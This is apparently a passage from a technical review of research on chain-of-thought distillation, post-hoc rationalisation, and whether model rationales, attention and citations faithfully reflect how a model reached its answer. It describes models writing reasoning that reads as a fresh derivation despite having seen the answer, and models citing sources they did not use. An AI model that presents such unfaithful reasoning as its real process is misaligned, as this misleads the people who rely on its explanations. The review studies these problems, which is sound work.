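In distillation, a small student model learns from the outputs of a larger teacher model. Developers often include the teacher's rationales as well as its answers, usually with the rationale first so that the student learns to reason its way to an answer. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, tried both orders. They gave the teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, each training question with its correct answer and had it write a rationale. The students were GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B.

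They used three sets of multiple-choice questions: CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), OpenBookQA (elementary science) and QuaRel (physical comparisons, such as whether a nerd or a bodybuilder would probably pitch a baseball faster). The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over the three students.

| What the student learned to write | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 66.5 | 58.4 | 69.8 |
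| Rationale, then answer | 69.5 | 66.4 | 73.7 |
| Answer, then rationale | 72.0 | 70.6 | 76.9 |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 26.6 | 38.5 | 32.9 |
| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 71.0 | 69.0 | 76.0 |
| Answer, then 15 key words of the rationale | 73.3 | 71.5 | 77.7 |
| Answer, then 15 words similar to the answer | 67.0 | 58.4 | 69.2 |

Putting the answer first was better in all nine combinations of student and question set, by about three points on average. This is odd at first sight, because a rationale that comes second can't help the student choose. A user can even stop the student as soon as it has given its answer. The rationale must therefore help during training. For a question $x$, answer $y$ and rationale $r$, training reduces

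$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(r \mid x, y)$$

The second term rewards the student for predicting the words of the rationale, and this changes the same weights that produce the answer.

The shuffled rationales are the most informative control. When the rationale followed the answer, shuffling its words lowered accuracy by at most three points. Students gained almost as much from scrambled words as from a coherent explanation, so their improvement did not come from learning to follow the argument. When the shuffled rationale came first, accuracy fell sharply, and on QuaRel it dropped well below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of those students probably never reached a usable answer. In a related test that masked many of the rationale's words, students trained with the rationale first often filled their output with mask symbols.

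The choice of words did matter. Wadhwa and colleagues estimated how much each word of a rationale contributed to a model's answer and kept the top 15, out of about 36 on average. In the pitcher example, these included "strength", "throw" and "faster". The 15 words worked as well as the whole rationale. Words that only resembled the answer gave no gain, and words that people chose as important, tested only on QuaRel, gave about half the usual gain (73.4%). The students seem to have learned which ideas connect a question to its answer, and people could identify the words that carried this information only roughly.

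Another possible explanation is that any extra text helps. When Wadhwa and colleagues put meaningless tokens before GPT-2's answer, accuracy rose, sometimes substantially, but never matched training with rationales. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a study of prompt-safety classifiers, found no earlier test of an empty sentence of matching length after the label, or of a reason borrowed from another question. The 15 similar words come close to the first control, and adding them after the answer did not help. Testing a borrowed reason would show whether a rationale has to fit its own question.

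This experiment measured only accuracy, not whether the students' own rationales were coherent or faithful. This omission is common in this line of work. For example, *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) leaves label-then-rationale outputs out of its performance tests because the label comes first with or without a rationale. The results are also relevant to FCGLI-HAR, where training on the later steps changes weights that the first decision also uses. A better first decision would therefore not show that the model had reasoned from the physical states.

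Later work mostly agrees that models do worse when trained to write the rationale before the answer. In *Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026), a 2-billion-parameter model was trained on 900 examples to answer questions about film clips. It improved strongly when a one- or two-sentence rationale followed the answer, but got worse when the rationale came first, partly because it began to favour the last option. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) compared rationale-first training with training on no rationale at all. Models that gave only a label or probability for dementia ranked a patient with the disease above one without it 73% of the time, against about 60% for models that wrote a rationale first.

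However, *TLRD* (2026) reports that models trained on labels alone almost completely lost the ability to explain their answers. When asked for an explanation, they often gave only another label, and one model's predictions became worse than before training. Training on a rationale after the label might preserve the ability to explain, but it would not make the explanations faithful.

### Reasoning written with the answer in view

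Developers who want a model to reason before it answers need training examples in that order. If they have only questions and answers, they can give a model both and ask it to write reasoning that leads to the answer. A model trained on these examples then writes its reasoning before its answer, even though the model that wrote the examples' reasoning had already been given the answer.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), gave a model the answer before the reasoning to help it learn from questions it could not solve. The model, GPT-J, first tried every training question with step-by-step reasoning, and they kept the attempts that reached the right answer. For the questions it got wrong, they marked the correct option as a hint and asked again, a step they call rationalisation. They then deleted the hints, trained the model on all the reasoning that had reached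 the right answer, as if it had produced all of it unaided, and repeated the cycle.

On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J reached 60.0% accuracy when trained on answers alone, 68.8% when trained with its own successful reasoning, and 72.5% when rationalisation was added. On school mathematics problems, rationalisation raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%, but it supplied only about 0.5% of the training set there.

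A correct answer is some evidence of good reasoning when the model has no hint, but it is a weak filter for quality once the model has seen the answer, because the model only has to repeat it. In one example, Billy is waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The model reasoned that people wait for flights at an airport, but answered "train station", the hinted option. Asked in another example where a town's courthouse is likely to be, the model wrote that the capital city is the location of a state's capital, and concluded "center of town". Zelikman and colleagues comment that many of these rationalisations look more like filling in a template than reasoning.

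The STaR paper measured accuracy and, on a small scale, how convincing the reasoning was. Twenty crowd workers tended to prefer STaR's rationales to those from prompting alone. But the model in that comparison had trained without rationalisation, so the result doesn't show the effect of hints. The workers' preferences also measure how plausible the rationales seemed, not how faithfully they reflect the way the model reached its answers.

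### Measuring how much the answer shapes the reasoning

*Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what goes wrong when developers use this kind of reasoning on a large scale. The reasoning $R$ in each training example is drawn from $P(R \mid Q, A)$, the distribution given both the question $Q$ and the answer $A$, but the model trained on these examples must later draw its reasoning from $P(R \mid Q)$. It may therefore learn to write as if it already knew the answer, going straight to a conclusion without exploring, and do badly when it does not know the answer.

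They measure the answer's influence in three ways, each a form of what they call anchoring. Suppose the question is what to take on a walk to keep soup hot, and the answer is "a vacuum flask".

Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's new content words that turn up in the reasoning:

$$A_{\text{lex}} = \frac{\sum_{w} \text{idf}(w)\,\min(\text{tf}_R(w), \text{tf}_A(w))}{\sum_{w} \text{idf}(w)\,\text{tf}_A(w)}$$

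The sums cover content words in the answer that are not in the question, $\text{tf}$ counts how often a word appears, and $\text{idf}$ gives rarer words more weight. If the only such words are "vacuum", with a weight of 2, and "flask", with a weight of 3, reasoning that mentions "flask" but not "vacuum" scores 3/5, or 0.6.

Trajectory anchoring is how much easier the next word becomes to predict, on average, for a model that can see the answer:

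$$A_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, R_{<t})\big) - H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{<t})\big) \Big]$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $R_{<t}$ is the reasoning so far, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the next token is certain. If the entropy at three points is 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 bits without the answer, and 1.2, 1.2 and 0.9 bits with it, the gaps are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, and the score is 0.4. The experiments sampled five points in each piece of reasoning.

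Probabilistic anchoring works in the other direction and measures how far the reasoning gives the answer away:

$$A_{\text{prob}} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\ell(A \mid Q, R) - \ell(A \mid Q)}{-\ell(A \mid Q)}\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average base-2 logarithm of the probability of each token in the answer. If the reasoning raises that probability from 1/16 to 1/8, $\ell$ goes from −4 to −3, and the score is 1/4. Good reasoning should also make its conclusion more predictable, so the score is hard to interpret when a question has only one right answer. For example, a sound calculation of 12 × 12 makes 144 almost certain, whether or not the writer saw the answer first. The score suits the open-ended chat questions that Peng and colleagues used, where reasoning written without seeing the answer does little to predict the exact wording of a long reply.

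### Hiding the answer, or planning around it

One remedy is to tell the model not to reveal the answer in its reasoning. In *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025), for example, the teacher received the correct label and had to justify it without writing "yes", "no" or a synonym. Peng and colleagues tested a plain instruction of this kind and a stronger one that threatened punishment. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B on a common scale from 0 to 100, where lower scores are closer to reasoning written without the answer.

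| Instruction | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Hide the answer, with a threat | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write a skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Hiding the answer removed a few of its words but made it more useful for predicting what the model would write next. The proposed explanation comes from the psychologist Daniel Wegner's work on thought suppression. People who try not to think of a white bear have to keep checking for it, which keeps the bear in mind. A model that must avoid the answer may likewise have to keep track of it.

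They describe this as a hypothesis and have not tested it inside a model. A simpler possibility is that a model forbidden to state the answer hints at it instead, and that these hints are easy to predict for anyone who knows the answer. The rise was also much smaller on Qwen3-8B, from 49.6 to 50.8 with the plain instruction and 50.4 with the threat. An earlier version of their work also seemed to show a rise, using a different measure, but they replaced that measure after the effect did not hold up under a better baseline. There is strong evidence that this instruction fails to remove the answer's influence, but weaker evidence that it increases that influence.

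Their own remedy, Structural Skeleton-guided Reasoning, has the model write a plan before the reasoning. Each step has one of eight tags, such as "inference", "evaluation" or "backtrack", and a short description of what to do that leaves out the result, such as "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full reasoning from this plan. A choice among eight tags carries at most three bits of information, so the tags of an eight-step plan can reveal at most 24 bits about the answer. The descriptions can leak more, and the model still sees the answer while it writes the full reasoning. The limit on the tags therefore does not guarantee the improvement in the table, which is an experimental result.

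In a second version, they first trained a large model to write skeletons reliably, then used its reasoning to train the students. These are the scores for one student, Qwen3-8B, on open-ended requests (ArenaHard), graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) and competition mathematics (AIME 2025).

| Reasoning used for training | ArenaHard | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | not given | 58.1 | 70.0 |
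| No restriction | 50.8 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Hide the answer | 51.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Hide the answer, with a threat | 52.8 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton, by prompting | 56.3 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton, from a trained teacher | 59.5 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

The trained version did best, with gains of up to about 10 points over hiding the answer. But every kind of training lowered this student's score on competition mathematics by at least 26 points. Peng and colleagues attributed this partly to the training questions, which contained little mathematics of that kind.

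The skeleton also gives the model a plan, so it changes more than anchoring. The ArenaHard score fell from 59.5 to 52.2 when the skeleton was mixed in with the reasoning instead of completed first. The results fit the idea that lower anchoring makes better training material, but they can't separate that effect from the benefit of planning.

Showing a model the answer does not always help. On a smaller set of questions, a strong model reasoned three times per question without the answer, and a student trained on its best attempts scored 46.7 on ArenaHard. A student trained on unrestricted reasoning with the answer in view scored 44.0, and the trained skeleton method produced a student that scored 55.1.

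These experiments measured the students' performance and how much the reasoning depended on the answer. They did not measure process faithfulness, and a training example can rate higher as a derivation while being less open about how it was produced. In one unrestricted explanation, the model stated that its explanation matched the response it had been given. A judge rated this explanation 3 out of 5 as a self-contained derivation and gave 5 to the skeleton versions, which read as if the model were working out the answer afresh. The model had the answer in view in every case, but acknowledged it most openly in the explanation rated 3.

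### Correct reasoning that teaches badly

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in mathematics, where they could check the answers. They gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 difficult problems, with and without a full solution. With the solution, its responses shrank from about 13,000 tokens per problem to about 1,900, and its average use of words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" fell from 182.5 times to 8.8.

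Kim and colleagues then trained copies of the model on 800 correct responses of each kind. On the 2024 AIME problems, the original model scored 54.8%. The copy trained on unaided reasoning scored 51.0%, and the copy trained on reasoning written with the solution scored 20.2%. Every training example reached the right answer, so a correct answer was not enough to make the reasoning good training data. The researchers think the second copy did worse because it expressed doubt less often, and expressing doubt helps the model notice mistakes. The two sets of responses also differed about sixfold in length, so this comparison alone cannot show that the missing doubt was responsible.

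Several studies from 2026 examine a related method, on-policy self-distillation. The student writes its own attempt without seeing the answer, and a copy of the model that can see the answer supplies a target for each next word. This avoids training the student on text it didn't write, but *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026) argues that the targets may still depend on information the student cannot work out from the question. The paper proposes giving the copy guidance about the structure of the problem instead of a full solution, much as the skeleton method does. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), showing the copy only the final answer worked less well than showing it an unrelated problem with its solution.

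A larger mismatch does not necessarily mean a larger benefit. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) found that adding the solution moved the copy's predictions further from the student's in all 12 settings it examined, but the largest lasting gains came from the kind of student attempts where this shift was smaller.

### A first answer that the model can overturn

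In all these methods the answer given to the model is correct, or at least fixed. HAR's first decision is the model's own and may be wrong, yet HAR also treats it as fixed. Chung, Du and Fu (2025), in *Thinker*, trained models to make a quick attempt and then reconsider it. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Each question has up to four stages:

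1. Fast thinking: the model answers in at most 1,000 tokens.
2. Verification: it checks that answer in up to 6,000 tokens and decides "yes" or "no".
3. Slow thinking: if it decided "no", it looks for another answer in up to 6,000 tokens.
4. Summary: during training only, it condenses a successful slow solution into at most 1,000 tokens.

Each stage has its own reward, so a poor first attempt gets no credit for a lucky recovery later. The verification reward also discourages a model from always giving the same verdict. If $p$ is the recent accuracy of the fast answers, correctly accepting a right answer earns $1-p$ and correctly rejecting a wrong one earns $p$. With $p$ at 25%, always accepting earns 0.75 a quarter of the time, and always rejecting earns 0.25 three-quarters of the time. Both average about 0.19, while a perfect checker averages 0.375.

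The summary stage resembles rationalisation in STaR, because the model explains an answer it already knows to be correct. But part of the reward for this stage is the probability of the summary given only the fast-thinking prompt. This penalises explanations that the model would be unlikely to write without knowing the answer, a problem close to the mismatch that Peng and colleagues describe.

With this training, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 27.9% accuracy across eight sets of mostly mathematical problems, compared with 24.9% when it was trained by reinforcement learning on ordinary question answering. A version of DeepSeek-R1 of the same size averaged 49.8%, compared with 45.9%. The fast answers alone scored 26.8% for Qwen and 37.6% for the DeepSeek model, so most of Qwen's gain was already present in its quick attempt, while the DeepSeek model relied much more on thinking again.

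Chung and colleagues also tested how much poor fast answers affect the final result. They kept the trained DeepSeek model for the later stages but took its fast answers from earlier points in training. Final accuracy fell from 49.8% to 36.3% with fast answers from the untrained model, but only to 49.2% with fast answers that were right 28.9% of the time. The later stages could recover from many wrong answers, provided that the first attempt contained something useful.

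A version of HAR modelled on Thinker could pick the wrong Mary story, look for the conflict, fail to find one, and try the other story. Its explanation, unlike HAR's, could affect the final answer because, like Thinker's verification text, it would come after the fast answer but before the model commits to it.

The analogy is imperfect because Thinker's prompt asks for concise steps before the fast answer, so the model writes a short chain of thought first. During training, the model moves on to slow thinking only when its fast answer is wrong. In use, it relies on its own check of that answer, so it can abandon a right answer that it mistakenly judges wrong.

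Chung and colleagues measured only Thinker's accuracy, on two models with 1.5 billion parameters. Sample outputs show the model revisiting and correcting its earlier steps, but the paper did not assess whether the reasoning was coherent or faithful. The verification stage also grew longer during training, with the model repeatedly confirming the same answer, so a long check does not prove that the model seriously considered a different one.

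## Whether the rationale draws on the text it cites

Zhang and colleagues claim that HAR makes rationales more coherent because the model attends more closely to the relevant text. If so, a model that cites the sentence in which Mary throws the donut away is using that sentence. Their evidence is that LLaMA's attention weights shifted towards the right sentences under HAR. That is encouraging, but a model can attend to a sentence without relying on it. A stronger test is to change the cited sentence and see whether the rationale changes too.

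### What attention weights are

A model such as LLaMA represents each token as a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, several components called attention heads combine information from the tokens so far. For the token at position $i$, a head computes

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{n \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_n / \sqrt{d})}$$

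The vector $v_j$ carries the information that the head can take from token $j$, and the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ sets how much of it goes into the mix. The weight depends on how well $q_i$, a vector from the current token, matches $k_j$, a vector from token $j$. Both vectors have $d$ entries. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so if a head gives "trash" a weight of 0.4 just before the model writes "inedible", 40% of that head's total weight is on "trash".

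### The measurement on LLaMA

Zhang and colleagues could not get attention weights from InstructGPT, so they measured only LLaMA's. They used its middle 20 layers, because earlier research had found the most transferable information about meaning there. They left out attention to the worked examples and to special characters. They then added up the weights within each sentence of the two stories and averaged these sums over some of the generated tokens. They rescaled the results to sum to 1 across all the sentences, so with ten sentences, an even spread gives each one 0.10.

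Their first measure, the attentional ratio, divides the average attention weight on the relevant text by the average on the rest. On TRIP, the relevant text is the implausible story when the model is choosing sentences, and the two conflicting sentences when it is giving physical states. They calculated the ratio only for cases where the model got the previous step right.

The other two measures relate attention to correct answers. Attention counts as correct if the average weight on the relevant sentences exceeds a threshold, which gives four possible outcomes:

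| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention above the threshold | true positive | false positive |
| Attention below the threshold | false negative | true negative |

Attentional precision is the share of cases above the threshold that have a right answer. Attentional recall is the share of right answers that are above the threshold. Zhang and colleagues averaged both over nine thresholds from 0.08 to 0.12.

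| Step | Benchmark | Method | Ratio | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing sentences | TRIP | ICL-U | 0.96 | 42.6 | 39.6 |
| Choosing sentences | TRIP | ICL-HAR | 1.07 | 75.2 | 48.7 |
| Choosing sentences | Tiered-ProPara | ICL-U | 0.90 | 14.8 | 30.6 |
| Choosing sentences | Tiered-ProPara | ICL-HAR | 1.80 | 51.1 | 58.2 |
| Giving states | TRIP | ICL-U | 1.23 | 43.0 | 35.4 |
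| Giving states | TRIP | ICL-HAR | 1.95 | 79.8 | 98.2 |
| Giving the product | Tiered-ProPara | ICL-U | 1.21 | 14.6 | 25.9 |
| Giving the product | Tiered-ProPara | ICL-HAR | 2.20 | 72.1 | 83.3 |

Every figure is higher with HAR. For the physical states on TRIP, a ratio of 1.95 means that in a typical pair of five-sentence stories, the two conflicting sentences get about 33% of the attention, compared with about 24% in the baseline and 20% if attention were spread evenly. Even with HAR, about two-thirds of the attention goes to other sentences.

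The pattern is mixed in one of their examples, where Tom finds that he is out of ice cream and later eats ice cream for dessert. HAR raised the attention on these two sentences from 9.0% and 8.6% to 21.3% and 15.4%. But a sentence about washing a knife, which comes from the other story and has nothing to do with the conflict, got 20.8%.

### How much the precision figures show

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the thresholds with a question about which passage describes energy turning into something else. The right passage is about earthquakes and has six sentences. It received 59.0% of the attention under the baseline and 83.7% under HAR, so each sentence averaged 0.098 (0.590/6) under the baseline and 0.140 (0.837/6) under HAR. Both averages exceed the example's threshold of 0.09. The baseline then chose the wrong sentence, and HAR chose the right one.

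The paper labels the baseline case a false negative, but under the paper's own definitions the case is a false positive, because the attention was correct and the answer was wrong. This may only be a slip in the text, but which label the analysis used matters, since false positives lower precision and false negatives lower recall.

The thresholds are also lenient in some cases and impossible to meet in others. A five-sentence story passes the lowest threshold with just over 40% of the attention, so the model can attend more to the wrong story and still count as attending correctly. A nine-sentence passage, like one about snow in Tiered-ProPara, cannot pass the two highest thresholds, because even with all the attention it would average only 0.111 per sentence.

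A larger problem is that precision means little without a base rate. If a model gets 80% of its answers right regardless of where it attends, then about 80% of its answers with correct attention will also be right. Under HAR, when LLaMA found the right sentences on TRIP, it got the states right 79% of the time (35.2/44.4), nearly the same as the 79.8% precision.

| Benchmark | Step under HAR | Precision (%) | Base rate (%) |
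|---|---|---|---|
| TRIP | Choosing sentences | 75.2 | 80 |
| TRIP | Giving states | 79.8 | 79 |
| Tiered-ProPara | Choosing sentences | 51.1 | 43 |
| Tiered-ProPara | Giving the product | 72.1 | 74 |

Precision is clearly above the base rate only for choosing sentences on Tiered-ProPara. On TRIP's last step, the figures imply that attention passed the threshold for about 49 of the 50 right answers and about 12 of the 13 wrong ones, so correct attention was almost as common when the model failed as when it succeeded.

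Zhang and colleagues do not report these base rates, which are calculated here from their published scores. The calculation assumes that they measured precision, like the ratio, only where the previous step was right, but the paper does not fully state which cases they counted. If they counted every TRIP case, the base rate for the last step would be 35%, well below the precision. Even then, low attention to the right sentences could simply reflect the earlier mistake, because a model that has named the wrong sentences goes on to discuss those.

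The same calculation fits the baseline less well. For the last step on Tiered-ProPara, it gives 37%, while the reported precision is 14.6%, though only about eight baseline cases had the right passage and sentence. The project's code page, *Heuristic Analytic Reasoning*, has saved outputs and scripts for the attention analysis, so other researchers could check the counts.

### Attention that comes from copying

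HAR's output format may explain part of the shift, because the model copies out each conflicting sentence before giving a state, while the baseline does not. A model copying a sentence is likely to attend to the original, whether or not it then uses that sentence to work out the state.

*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) examines attention heads that help models copy. When a word reappears in a text, these heads make the word that followed it earlier more likely to come next. When the researchers replaced the earlier occurrence of the repeated word, removing the match, only 7% to 26% of the heads' contribution to the following word remained. Repeated text is thus a strong trigger for copying. The experiment did not involve HAR, but HAR's output contains this kind of repetition.

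Zhang and colleagues averaged attention over a subset of the generated tokens without specifying which ones. If the subset includes the copied words, the measurement partly records copying. The measurement also leaves out attention to the model's own output. When the model writes "inedible", it could be relying on the nearest mention of the trash, which is in the copy it has just made. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) offers a way to fill this gap by scoring how much every earlier sentence, including those the model wrote, influences each generated one.

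*Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, a write-up of experiments on legal reasoning, gives a similar warning. Hiding an indictment's facts mainly affected the sentences where the model restated them. Many of the apparent links between distant sentences may have come from shared words rather than reasoning.

A simple control would be to make HAR name two irrelevant sentences and measure where the attention goes. If it moves to those sentences just as strongly, naming a sentence is enough to draw attention to it.

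### Whether attention explains an answer

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain what a model does. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared the weights with another measure of each input's importance, how sensitive the output is to small changes in it. The two measures often did not correlate. Jain and Wallace also found very different sets of attention weights that led to the same prediction. If a model would give the same answer while attending to other words, its attention to these words is a weak explanation of the answer.

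Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this depends on what counts as an explanation. They also argued that a fair test has to consider the whole model, because changing the attention weights after training can produce combinations the model would never have learned. They proposed four tests, including comparing the model with one that spreads its attention evenly and training a model from the start to use different attention weights. The alternative weights did poorly on one test, so Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the earlier results had not ruled out attention as an explanation.

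*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that both sides mostly wanted to know which input words mattered for a prediction, and recommends using methods designed for that purpose instead.

Much of this early work used small classifiers, often with older designs than today's language models. Newer experiments support the doubts about raw attention weights but also show how to use them better. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) tested whether attention predicts what happens when part of the input is removed. Averaging attention over all heads worked for some models and badly for others. When a model had to find a player's shortest field goal in a football report, one head attended to the three distances the player had kicked, but the average over all heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary word.

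Their solution was to learn how far to trust each head. The score for a piece of text $s$ is

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to $s$, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is that head's coefficient. They fitted the coefficients on 2,000 examples, removing random parts of each one 32 times. The scores then predicted the effects of removal about as well as methods that run many removals for every new example. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses a similar approach for models that reason about images.

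Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, explain why the raw weights can mislead. A token's contribution also depends on the length and direction of its vector:

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\, \frac{\lVert v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert}\, \cos(o_i, v_j)$$

A token's contribution to an attention head's output depends on the length of its vector as well as its attention weight. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 3 pointing the same way. The first adds 0.08 to the output and the second adds 0.6, so the second token makes 88% of the contribution with a fifth of the attention. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone removed tokens from four language models, raw attention was the worst of four measures at identifying the important ones.

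A well-known example is the first token of a text, which often gets a lot of attention but contributes little. Zhang and colleagues probably avoided this distortion by leaving out special characters and the worked examples. But they combined the attention from many layers into one number per sentence without checking which heads affected the output.

Increasing a model's attention to a word also doesn't always change what the model does. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, artificially raised the attention on punctuation and words such as "the" and "of" by 16% to 24%. This had no effect on two models, appeared to harm a third, and had mixed effects on a fourth that roughly cancelled out. The models were small and these words carry little meaning, so the result is weak evidence about attention to important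 words.

Input that receives little attention can also have a large effect on the output. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), a study of a model trained on number theory, the input position with the largest effect received almost no attention.

By current standards, attention is useful evidence once researchers have checked it against the effects of changing the input. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, also finds that raw attention weights are not enough to show what caused an output. HAR's attention results have not been checked this way, so they give a reason to test whether HAR is faithful to its context but do not show that it is.

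### Removing the text

The usual check is to remove a piece of text and measure how much less likely the same output becomes. For an output $Y$, an input $X$ and a piece of text $s$, the drop is

$$\Delta(s) = \log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X \text{ without } s)$$

If removing the sentence about the trash lowers the probability of "inedible" from 0.8 to 0.1, the natural log probability drops by about 2.1. If the probability stays at 0.8, the drop is zero. Testing every sentence separately takes one extra run per sentence, which requires little compute for ten short sentences but a lot for long documents. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few runs are enough to estimate all the drops at once.

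If removing a cited passage has little effect, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may have learned the same information in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a programming manual that correctly describes a command. A model that learned the command in training can answer without the manual, so removing the relevant passage changes little even though the passage supports the answer.

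They compared how four methods ranked the same passages before and after a model had been trained on some of the content. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They treat this as a failure of the methods, but some of the change in rankings could be correct, since a model that has learned a fact may depend less on the passage.

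They also recommend combining two tests, one that removes the important passages and one that keeps only those passages. If $A$ is the model's accuracy under each condition, then

$$\text{utility} = \frac{A_{\text{only}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{removal impact} = \frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{removed}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{none}}}$$

Suppose accuracy is 20% with no text, 80% with the full text, 65% with only the chosen passages and 70% with only the remaining text. The utility is 0.75, but the removal impact is only 0.17. The chosen passages provide most of the benefit of the full text, but the model can get a similar benefit from the remaining text.

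Prompt chaining is a rough keep-only test for HAR. When LLaMA had found the right sentences on TRIP, it got the states right 69% of the time from those sentences alone, compared with 79% from the full text, so the cited sentences were usually enough. Zhang and colleagues don't report a test that removes only the cited sentences.

### Citations that are correct but unused

Research on citations has tested the link between an answer and its source more directly. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document causally affected the statement it supports. If a citation is faithful, altering the relevant information in the document should change the statement or make the model rely on something else, and adding irrelevant text should not change the citation.

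They tested the second prediction on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built to answer with citations. After the model answered a question, they took a short phrase it had given a citation for, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the answer had already cited it for something else.

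Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a 7-billion-parameter model. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. They then inserted four words from its answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead, even though the article was still available.

They also added a control that the original test lacked, measuring how often the model cited the document without the added phrase. This mattered most for documents that the answer already cited elsewhere. The model cited these in 79% to 90% of cases with the phrase and 100% without it, because they had selected documents that the model already cited. The high rate with the phrase therefore doesn't show that the phrase caused the citations. When they counted only the citation attached to the sentence in question, the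 phrase moved it in 11% to 20% of cases. HAR's attentional precision needs a base rate for the same reason.

The control rate for relevant but uncited documents was zero, so the control gives no reason to discount their figure of about one in seven. That figure is much lower than 57% partly because they counted every case, while Wallat and colleagues counted only those in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer. Both tests are also ambiguous, because once the phrase is in the document, a model instructed to answer from the documents has some grounds for citing that document.

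Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited measurably more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run to the other. For a question about the capital of Uganda, the activity at the word "Uganda" in the question strongly affected whether the model added a citation. The activity at the answer itself was not among the most decisive factors. The model seems to decide whether to cite partly by matching names between the question and the document, rather than by checking where its answer came from. This is one model answering very simple questions,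 so other models may work differently.

Name matching could also produce correct citations on TRIP. The donut appears in only three of the five sentences of Mary's implausible story. A model that picked sentences 4 and 5 because both mention the donut would score as consistent without using the fact that the donut goes in the trash in one of them.

### How to test HAR on TRIP

A direct test would start with the TRIP cases that LLaMA fully justified under HAR. For the Mary stories, the researcher would keep the model's output fixed up to the point where it gives the donut's state after sentence 4, and record the probabilities of "inedible" and "edible". The researcher would then change sentence 4 so that Mary puts the donut on a plate, and record the probabilities again. Changing the sentence is better than deleting it because it reverses the right answer, and a model relying only on general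 knowledge about donuts could not get both versions right.

The test needs a control, since any edit might disturb the model a little. The researcher could change "Mary went to the fridge" to "Mary walked to the fridge", which should have no effect on the donut. With $L$ as the logarithm of the odds of "inedible" against "edible", the effect of the cited sentence is

$$D = L_{\text{control edit}} - L_{\text{cited edit}}$$

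Suppose "inedible" has a probability of 88% after the control edit and 20% after the edit to sentence 4, and "edible" has the remaining probability in each case. Then $D$ is 1.99 − (−1.39), or about 3.4. A value near zero would mean the state did not depend on the sentence the model cited.

Because HAR copies the sentence into its output, the researcher would have to edit the story and the copy separately. The pattern of answers would then show which one the model relies on:

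| Sentence 4 in the story | The model's copy | Answer if it relies on the story | Answer if it relies on the copy | Answer if it relies on neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trash | trash | inedible | inedible | inedible |
| plate | trash | edible | inedible | inedible |
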